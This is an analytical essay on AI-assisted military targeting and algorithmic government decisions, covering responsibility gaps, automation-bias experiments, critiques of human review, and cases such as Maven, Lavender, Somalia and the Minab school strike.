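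Some philosophers suggest that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a system does. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes that oversight bodies do something similar for AI's contribution to decisions to go to war. Whether this would work depends on what people want from responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four things that may be lost: a person who deserves blame, someone who can explain her reasons to those affected, an official who answers to a public forum, and people who feel obliged to prevent the harm. A general who accepted responsibility in advance could face a parliament and might take more care. She still couldn't tell a widow why the system targeted her husband, and she wouldn't deserve punishment merely because she had agreed to accept it.

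### The nearest operator

A rule that some human must always be responsible may put the blame on whoever happened to be closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses that term for a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. *This morning’s Observer column* quotes her as saying that a moral crumple zone "protects the integrity of the technological system" at the operator's expense. The column's examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France jet and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

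A self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona in March 2018. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking when Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors decided the company wasn't criminally liable and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

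The investigators concluded that Vasquez had been watching her phone and could probably have stopped in time if she had been watching the road. An operator who is partly at fault, as Vasquez was, can still be a crumple zone if her share of the blame is much larger than her share of the control.

This complicates the reply that commanders can answer for the systems they use. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to decide on target recommendations from an AI system that she didn't build and can't fully audit, yet must answer for them. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) warns that being able to trace a decision is not the same as accountability. A log may show which officer pressed the button, but not whether she could reasonably have refused. Under a fair system, investigators would examine what the commander could have known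 and done in the time she had, then question the people who gave her so little time.

### Being recognised as a person

Some people object to a weapon killing an enemy soldier even when the killing is lawful and a general accepts full responsibility. They think a process that cannot recognise a person as a person should not kill or judge one. Gisel says that weapons which target people reduce them to data. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, argues that software which identifies a human being as a target has already turned him into an object, and that treating people as less than human helped remove moral restraint in past mass violence. She thinks anyone who decides to kill should have to struggle with the decision.

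Such recognition stopped George Orwell from shooting a fascist soldier in Spain who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot at fascists, and that a man holding up his trousers was not a fascist but a fellow creature. The law would have allowed him to fire. An engineer could program a weapon to spare soldiers who surrender, but it is much less clear how she would program it to spare a man for Orwell's reason.

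The argument also applies to civil decisions. An asylum seeker who loses her case may want to know that somebody listened to her story, even if software would have reached the same result. But she might prefer software to an official who despises her.

Critics point out that war already kills people without recognising them. An artillery crew may never see the people it hits, and a landmine explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. Recognition doesn't guarantee mercy either. In Rwanda in 1994, many of the killers knew their victims by name. If soldiers would kill 15 civilians in an operation and machines would kill ten, anyone who insists on soldiers for the sake of dignity has to justify the five additional deaths to the victims' families.

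Sparrow returned to the question in "Robots and Respect", an article that Ethics & International Affairs (2016) interviewed him about. He conceded that the strongest form of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If it is just a tool that people use to kill, what counts as disrespect depends largely on convention. He still thought that was enough to justify a ban. Conventions can matter a great deal, as they do in the treatment of enemy corpses. But they can also change, and a generation that grows up with autonomous weapons may find them no more insulting than artillery.

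### Time to object

The political argument is that slowness is useful in itself. If a decision takes several days, officials can refuse, lawyers can go to court, allies can complain and journalists can find out. The decision-maker may also change her mind. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike and chose a naval blockade only after several days of argument. Kennedy later said that they would probably have chosen less prudently if they had had to act within the first 24 hours.

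In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz recalls a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener thought that machines and people work on such different time scales that relying on computers in war and politics could easily end in disaster. Even a machine that follows orders correctly may carry out a mistaken one before anyone has a chance to object.

Courts sometimes protect delay for this reason. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer people on welfare a hearing before it stops their payments. The judges knew that the state would go on paying some people who weren't entitled to welfare and would never get the money back. But a hearing six months later is little use to someone who can't buy food in the meantime.

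Delay may not require a human decision-maker. A welfare office could let software decide and then wait four weeks before stopping the payment. This might protect claimants better than an official who approves the decision in ten seconds and stops the money the same day. The argument for delay therefore supports notice and a pause more directly than it supports human approval. The pause only helps if someone reads claimants' objections and has the power to act on them.

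Waiting can also be the wrong choice, as it is with an incoming missile. Delay is most valuable when the harm is permanent and the need isn't urgent. Most arrests and deportations and many planned air strikes meet both conditions, but very little of what Phalanx does meets them.

### What the Red Cross and the campaigners want

The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* reports that the ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operators can't adequately predict and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. In August 2026 Spoljaric and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, warned that the world was close to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". At the time, experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are consistent with this, since that drone was looking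 for fuel rather than people.

The two bans have different justifications. The legal and responsibility arguments support the ban on unpredictable weapons, because a commander can't judge or answer for an attack she couldn't foresee. The ban on weapons that target people relies more on dignity, although the difficulty of recognising surrender also supports it. That ban would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone, but the ban on unpredictable weapons might have, depending on how well the drone's operators could have predicted where it would explode.

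Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, jointly asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They made the request on 12 November, shortly before governments met in Geneva to review the UN treaty on conventional weapons. Their reasons include unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and weaker accountability for violations (Human Rights Watch, 2026). They also argue that governments should act before armies depend on these weapons.

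These proposals would leave out many uses of AI. A treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover a decision-support system that puts a man's name on a list for an officer to approve, because the system isn't an autonomous weapon. But the list also reduces him to data, and if the officer approves it within seconds, nobody has time to object.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), Schwarz objects that people working on "responsible AI" demand too little. They mostly ask how a system can comply with the law, but an attack can be lawful and still be wrong. She understands responsibility as a relation in which one person answers to another, because the word comes from Latin words for making a pledge in return. Engineers can't build that relation into a weapon. She would rather ask whether what armies are doing now is likely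 to lead to a more violent future.

It is a good question, but hard for a lieutenant to answer in 90 seconds. A legal rule gives her a reason to refuse an order and gives a court a standard to judge her by. Schwarz could fairly reply that she is asking the governments that buy the weapons, and that the laws of war were never meant to be a checklist. The two approaches conflict only if governments treat a lawyer's approval as sufficient.

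### A perfectly accurate machine

Even if a weapon never misidentified anything and did exactly what its commander ordered, a person would still have to judge whether an attack was proportionate. Such a weapon would always recognise who was a soldier, who had surrendered and how many civilians were in a building. It would apply the rule of distinction better than any soldier, so most of the legal argument for reserving decisions to people would disappear. But nobody can measure how many civilian lives a bridge is worth, so there is no correct answer about proportionality for the machine to find. A person would have to make that judgement, and make it again when the battle changed.

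The responsibility gap would nearly close. Matthias was worried about errors, and this machine makes none. Sparrow's aircraft also got the facts right, but it acted for its own reasons. If a weapon only follows orders, its commander is plainly responsible for those orders. Nor could the nearest operator be blamed for malfunctions, since there would be none.

The dignity argument would still hold, but acting on it would then mean accepting the most avoidable deaths, because the machine would have spared every civilian whom a human soldier killed by mistake. Anyone who still insisted on using human soldiers would have to believe that being killed by a process that can't recognise a person is a wrong serious enough to justify those deaths. Some people do believe this, and better engineering won't change their minds.

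The case for delay would also hold if the software were perfectly accurate, and in some situations it would be stronger. Suppose a president orders the arrest of everyone who organised last week's strike. Poor software would catch the wrong people, miss many of the organisers and give the rest time to find a lawyer or leave the country. A perfectly accurate system could find them all by the next morning.

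## Whether approving a machine's recommendation amounts to control

A government can require a person to make a decision and still use a decision-support system to prepare it. This arrangement appeals to people with very different views because the state keeps much of the system's speed and a person still answers for the result. But the person controls the decision only if she is able and willing to stop a bad recommendation. If she isn't, her approval is a formality that slightly delays the decision.

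Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Military Times. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the commission that when AI speeds up the kill chain, it can be hard to establish whether anybody really exercised judgement before a strike.

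### What the person approving needs

To control a decision, a person needs independent information about it, enough time to use that information, the competence to spot a mistake, the authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. She needs all five. An expert with an hour to decide can't catch a factual error if her only evidence is the software's own summary. A well-informed captain probably won't stop a doubtful strike if she lost a promotion over her last two refusals.

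The hearing opened with a case that shows why independent information matters. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, saw two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw that the man was panicking, and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A system that reported two men firing a machine gun would have been accurate, and an officer who saw only that report would have had little reason to refuse a recommendation to fire.

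Competence includes knowing how the software fails. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that a small change in the input to a statistical AI system can produce a very different output. So an officer who has watched such a system correctly identify 50 convoys can't be sure that it will identify the next one, which might be driving through snow.

Procedures often penalize refusal. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation and a call to a superior, a busy reviewer will approve some cases she doubts. Her superiors may also blame her if a man she spared later kills somebody, but if she approves a strike on the wrong man, she can say she followed the system. The Pentagon's monthly reports on cycle time add to the pressure to approve.

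Even a reviewer with all five can't change rules that other people set earlier. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that if commanders decide beforehand how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within that limit. The reviewer can check whether a strike stays within that limit.

### How much time each target gets

Suppose a force approves 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One team reviewing them in turn would have about 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes. Working out how much time was available to review each target therefore requires knowing the number of review teams as well as the number of targets.

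Reviewers have less time than the average suggests when many targets arrive at once. If half the targets arrive within two hours, each of the 20 teams gets 25 of them and has less than five minutes for each. But some targets need only a brief final review. Analysts may have studied an airbase for months before the war, so the last reviewer only has to confirm that nothing has changed. That check matters because a site's use can change. The school that a missile hit in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 had once been inside a naval compound. Eighty-six seconds might be enough for the check if the reviewer has a recent photograph, but it is not enough to find out who is living in a house.

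### How errors get through

How many mistakes the reviewer catches depends partly on how much time she has. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 5 per cent of them are wrong, and she catches half the errors. She stops 25 wrong recommendations and approves the other 25. The table, which also uses invented figures, shows what happens if she catches fewer, or if the software improves and the state uses it more.

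| Recommendations | Wrong ones | Share of errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | Half | 25 |
| 1,000 | 50 (5%) | One in ten | 45 |
| 5,000 | 100 (2%) | Half | 50 |
| 5,000 | 100 (2%) | One in ten | 90 |

The software in the last two rows is much more accurate, but the state uses it five times as often, so twice as many errors reach the reviewer. Unless her superiors hire more people, she also has a fifth as much time for each recommendation. Because a smaller share of the recommendations are wrong, she has more reason to assume that the next one is fine. Better software could therefore lead her to catch a smaller share of the errors.

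Her approval rate doesn't show which row she is in. A reviewer who catches half of the 50 errors and never rejects a good recommendation approves 97.5 per cent of what she sees. A reviewer who rejects 25 recommendations at random has the same approval rate but catches only one or two errors.

To tell these reviewers apart, somebody has to establish afterwards which recommendations were wrong. Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was doing this for its thousands of strikes. In May 2026 the department's inspector general found that it had lost or reassigned staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, that it had stopped funding a platform for data on it, and that a senior committee on the subject had stopped meeting. The Pentagon doesn't have to disclose in its annual report to Congress on civilian casualties whether AI contributed to an incident, and Klasing wants Congress to require that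 disclosure.

### Experiments with aircraft

Researchers have tried to measure automation bias directly. The bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or to miss a problem because the software didn't warn them (errors of omission). Most of the experiments below deal with errors of commission.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used a few visible features to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested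 or still in testing.

People who knew the least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure how often people deferred, not how often deferring hurt them. Many participants also had good reason to defer, since the average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, about the same as tossing a coin. Participants changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so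 the result can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those seem to be percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

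The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was, roughly as a good reviewer should. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6 per cent), while the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and it concludes that people ignore good advice more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful because the total appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who then had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and about four rounds in nine came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 that the paper counts. Some of the reported rejections may therefore be trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

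Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better results, but don't claim to have shown it. Cadets differ from other students in many ways, and the two groups took the test three years apart. A volunteer at a computer is also under much less pressure than an officer whose soldiers are under fire.

### Deference that depends on the victim

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions by public bodies. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. But in the second experiment, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic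 minority, with no significant difference between algorithmic and expert predictions.

The participants in those two experiments were members of the public. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and this time no selective deference either. The researchers thought the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had just brought down the government, might have made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could fade as people forget the scandal.

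Selective deference would be hard to see in the total number of errors caught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 25 wrong recommendations concern the majority and 25 concern a minority. A reviewer who catches 20 of the first group and five of the second has caught half the errors overall. An auditor who looked only at the total would think the reviewer treated both groups alike.

### Doctors and newer AI systems

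Doctors review one case after another, often with software that suggests an answer, so medical experiments are a reasonable guide to what happens in other offices that work this way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

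The inexperienced readers therefore got about one in five of the misleading cases right, and the experts nearly half. Real products should make fewer mistakes than the pretend AI in the experiment, so these rates may not apply in a hospital. It isn't obvious whether they would be higher or lower there, because a more reliable product would mislead doctors less often but give them more reason to trust it.

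Studies of large language models suggest that the problem continues with newer systems. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors could consult a model that gave wrong recommendations. These doctors had training in AI and did not have to use the model, but its errors still made their diagnoses less accurate.

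*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affected specialists estimating the share of cancerous cells in a tissue sample. They gave an estimate, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. In 560 cases, they moved to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7 per cent of all the cases. That rate was much the same with and without time pressure, but the mistakes were larger when the specialists had to hurry. There were too few cases to test this pattern statistically. If it holds elsewhere, an agency that counts its reviewers' mistakes without measuring their size could miss the harm caused by time pressure.

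A small amount of extra work can discourage people from correcting a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort, or if they already viewed AI favourably.

Other evidence suggests that these experiments exaggerate the danger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and these people had no stake in the answers. The four studies that found no automation bias all tested experts on tasks close to their real work. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and wrong suggestions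 misled them badly.

People can also fail by ignoring good advice, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did. In one trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A person who rejects more recommendations is therefore not necessarily a better reviewer.

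### Green's argument that review protects bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments have misunderstood what human review can do. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Seven required "meaningful" human involvement, but none defined it precisely. In general, those seven required that the reviewer be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm.

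Green argues that letting officials override an algorithm, explaining its recommendations to them, and training or instructing them to check its output are all unlikely to help much. Many officials can already override the algorithm, but they often do it badly. American judges who receive risk scores frequently detain defendants whom the software recommends releasing, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

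His second argument is about politics.

1. People object to an algorithm because it is inaccurate or unfair.
2. The government answers that an official will review every decision.
3. The official can't reliably find the errors.
4. The objection loses much of its force anyway, so the agency can adopt a system that it couldn't otherwise have defended.
5. When somebody is harmed, the official takes the blame and the leaders who chose the system escape it.

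The last step is Elish's moral crumple zone again, but here the rule meant to protect the public helps create it. Green's example of the earlier steps is *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use scores if they never change a sentence. But the court's worries about error and bias remain if they sometimes do.

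He accuses governments of describing their algorithms in whichever way suits them at the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

The third step is the weakest because it depends on evidence that is mixed. Part of Green's argument would hold even if this step were wrong. He thinks some uses of software, such as facial recognition by the police, would be unjust even if reviewers caught every error, and that good review would make those uses harder to oppose. But that is an objection to what the government is doing, and a reviewer could not answer it.

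Much also depends on what a government would do if it couldn't use review as a defence. Green wants agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the proposed review works, and to obtain public approval before using the system. That would rightly put the burden of justification on the agencies. But an agency that faced only a weaker review rule might remove the reviewing official and save her salary. Green's proposal would also be hard to apply to military targeting, because the armed forces would want to keep most of the evidence secret.

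### Whether better review is possible

Green accepts that reviewers sometimes do well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and software gives them a risk score for each one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a period when a fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to reject a score. They could do this because they had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score.

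Other reviewers had much less information. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police officers judged the system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. The officers could compare the two faces but knew nothing else about the person on camera.

Training probably helps, but it matters what people learn. Experience of the task protected the radiologists to some extent. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology trainees, the odds of automation bias were about 90 per cent lower among the more advanced trainees, though the sample is too small for that figure to be reliable. Training in AI has a more mixed record, since the doctors who had it still followed wrong recommendations. An army that wants better reviewers might benefit from teaching them more about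 targets, not just software.

Another method is to make people decide before they see the recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the techniques that reduce over-reliance. But everyone in the aircraft experiments and the cancer experiment answered first, and some still gave up a right answer. The method is also slow, because an officer who assesses the raw images first has to do much of the work herself, and the state loses some of the speed it bought the software for.

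Explanations are quicker, but their results are mixed. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. For example, an officer can judge a dated photograph of men unloading rockets at a building's door in a few seconds, provided that it shows the right building. She has nothing to check if she is told only that the building is a weapons store "because of its pattern of activity".

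A second reviewer helps only if she works independently. If two reviewers each catch half of 50 errors and their mistakes are unrelated, 12 or 13 errors get through, instead of the 25 that one reviewer would miss. If the second reviewer sees that the first has already approved, she may catch hardly any of the remaining errors.

Agencies could measure how much control reviewers have by adding recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays. Mysyshyn told the commission that tests should use realistic time pressure and check whether operators can actually interrupt the system. A test in a quiet classroom would reveal little about how well officers review targets under pressure.

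Limits on workload have less direct evidence, since none of these experiments tested one. The case for them rests on earlier research, summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which found that time pressure may increase over-reliance and that people rely on software less when they expect to justify their decisions. Limits would also mean more reviewers or longer waits. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets a day require 21 teams on duty at all times, or 63 teams working eight-hour shifts. A commander with six teams on duty could review only 288 targets a day, leaving 712 waiting.

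## What AI-assisted targeting has done in war

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. One was a primary school in the town of Minab, where the missiles killed about 120 children. Because officers had prepared the target list with Palantir's Maven Smart System, many people want to know how far the software was to blame.

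Armies keep most of the evidence about AI-assisted targeting secret. Some of what outsiders know comes from official statements, satellite images and wreckage, but the most damaging claims about AI in Gaza and Iran come from anonymous officers and officials.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the project's two main parts. Computer-vision software trained on huge quantities of drone video picks out people, vehicles and equipment in images. The Maven Smart System shows these detections on one screen with data from radar, satellites and written reports, and officers can use it to plan and coordinate attacks.

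The American military divides the kill chain for a moving target into six steps.

| Step | What the military has to do | What Maven contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice a possible target | Marks people, vehicles and equipment in video and satellite images |
| Fix | Establish what it is and where | Combines reports from different sensors on one map |
| Track | Follow it | Follows the object and helps build a record of its movements |
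| Target | Decide whether and how to attack | Assembles and sorts the proposed targets, and helps match them to weapons |
| Engage | Carry out the attack | Helps commanders coordinate the units involved, whose crews fire the weapons |
| Assess | Check the result | Brings new images and reports into the same system |

Maven is a decision-support system because people still approve the strikes. Its speed is easier to demonstrate than its accuracy. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, which fell to roughly 30 per cent in snow. The current version is probably better, but even the earlier one could be useful because it could search thousands of images that no soldier had time to open.

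An American raid in Syria in October 2019 shows what can go wrong at the "find" step. Special forces were attacking the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, when Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

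If Barakat was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but someone was wrong about the people inside it. Better detection doesn't fix that kind of mistake, and it may lead to more of them because it gives commanders more vehicles whose occupants they could misjudge.

Buildings usually get onto a target list because an analyst identified them as a base or a factory, perhaps years before a war, and entered them in a database. Maven can then sort and display those entries without having identified the buildings itself, which seems to be what happened in Minab.

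### Gaza

Israel's military has spoken publicly about the Gospel, a system that searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that seem to belong to the enemy. It recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, who led the military until 2023, said its targeting division produced 100 targets per day during the war of May 2021, compared with about 50 per year previously. Another program, Fire Factory, cuts hours of work to minutes by assigning approved targets to aircraft, calculating the munitions and proposing a schedule.

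At Kohavi's figure of 100 targets a day, the division would have produced about 1,100 in that 11-day war. He said Israel attacked about half of the division's targets, which would be about 550. But another count attributes only about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck to the Gospel. Kohavi was describing a division with hundreds of staff as well as software, so some of the increase probably came from those people.

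The pace rose again after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. By mid-December the Israeli military said it had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, and that it was hitting as many as 250 a day. NPR couldn't establish how many of those targets the Gospel had recommended.

The Israeli air force ran out of targets in the wars of 2014 and 2021. This limited the bombing, though nobody had planned it that way, much as poor logistics once protected subjects who were out of their ruler's sight. Software that keeps adding targets removes this limit, even if every target is genuine.

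Some targets may not be genuine, and the software may struggle to tell. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, examined the 2021 war and found that the system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had thrown away the intelligence on sites they rejected. A model trained on few examples of innocent buildings will have trouble recognising one. The institute's vice president said he hoped the military had since corrected this.

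The evidence about Lavender, which lists people rather than buildings, is mostly testimony. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, which shared the material with the Guardian. The officers said Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men with suspected links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to them, the army approved its widespread use after checking a sample and finding Lavender 90 per cent accurate. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human". The officers also said commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and often attacked these men at home with unguided bombs that destroyed the whole house.

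If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 men who belonged to neither group. This figure doesn't show how many men the army killed by mistake, because the list changed over time and nobody has published how many of the men on it the army attacked. The error rate may also be off, since the sample check presumably relied on other intelligence that could be wrong.

The Israeli military denies much of this. It says it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts who is one. According to the military, the officers were describing a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because the directives set out what analysts should do, while the officers described what they did when their superiors wanted more targets. Six witnesses are stronger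 evidence than one, but they may not have known how other units worked. Records of how long each approval took would settle much of the dispute, but the military hasn't published any.

Even if the officers were right about everything, commanders, not Lavender, decided how many civilians the army would accept killing and which bombs to use. Lavender supplied names to which they could apply those rules. A targeting official told the Guardian that the army had not bombed the homes of junior Hamas members in earlier operations. A rule that permits 15 civilian deaths per target allows far more deaths with thousands of targets than with fifty. This increase in targets is probably the strongest connection between AI and the death toll in Gaza, but it is an inference, and nobody can say how many people would have died without the software.

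### Somalia

Maven also arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase that American special forces used. By then the United States had been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, for about a decade. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, and The Intercept, an American news site, published an analysis of what followed, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). The analysis reports more civilian harm after Maven's introduction and finds no evidence that Maven made strikes more accurate.

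The claim that nobody has shown a benefit is much easier to defend than the headline's suggestion that AI led to the deaths, because too many other things changed in 2017. Oladipo (2026) notes in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* that the Pentagon lowered the threshold for strikes that year, let lower-ranking commanders approve them and reduced the certainty it required about civilian casualties. Strikes surged that April, eight months before Maven arrived, after President Trump declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities", according to Amnesty's findings in Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*.

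The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 48 strikes during Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 during Trump's first four, about nine times as many a year. If each strike had remained as dangerous to civilians as before, the yearly harm would have risen about ninefold even without AI.

Dividing the deaths by the number of strikes removes that problem, but it still doesn't separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 strikes killed 10 civilians before 2017 and 15 afterwards. The looser rules might have raised the toll to 20 and Maven then lowered it to 15. Or the rules might have raised it only to 12 and Maven added three more deaths. A before-and-after comparison would show the same increase in both cases.

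Other research suggests that the rules matter. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 operations in those countries and linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept. The investigation didn't test Maven's effect separately.

Counts of civilian harm in Somalia are also small and disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020 Airwars had identified 61 alleged cases since 2007, 31 of them backed by reasonable evidence or confirmed by the US military. Airwars' later tally, *US Forces in Somalia*, lists 37 such cases involving deaths in almost 19 years, or about two a year, so a single bad strike could change the apparent trend. It estimates that 91 to 167 civilians died in these cases, while American forces have confirmed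 five deaths. In 2019 the US command for Africa said that none of its 110 strikes since June 2017 had killed or injured a civilian, so a researcher relying on that figure would have found no harm for Maven to reduce.

A good test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon could do this, but it classifies the number of strikes that used Maven. Researchers could instead compare Somalia with a war where the rules changed at the same time but the Pentagon didn't introduce Maven. They can't use Iraq and Syria, because the Pentagon introduced Maven there in the same month as in Somalia.

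### The school in Minab

*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of the Minab strike. It draws on Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials, some of whom were directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Anyone can check part of this account against commercial satellite images. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, but by 2017 it seems to have had its own walls and entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

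In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to MIDB, the official database that the US uses to develop targets. The building came up for review several more times, but nobody updated the database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, another Bloomberg report. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering changes by hand. Congress's auditors said in 2020 that it was "unable to meet current needs", and its replacement is years behind schedule.

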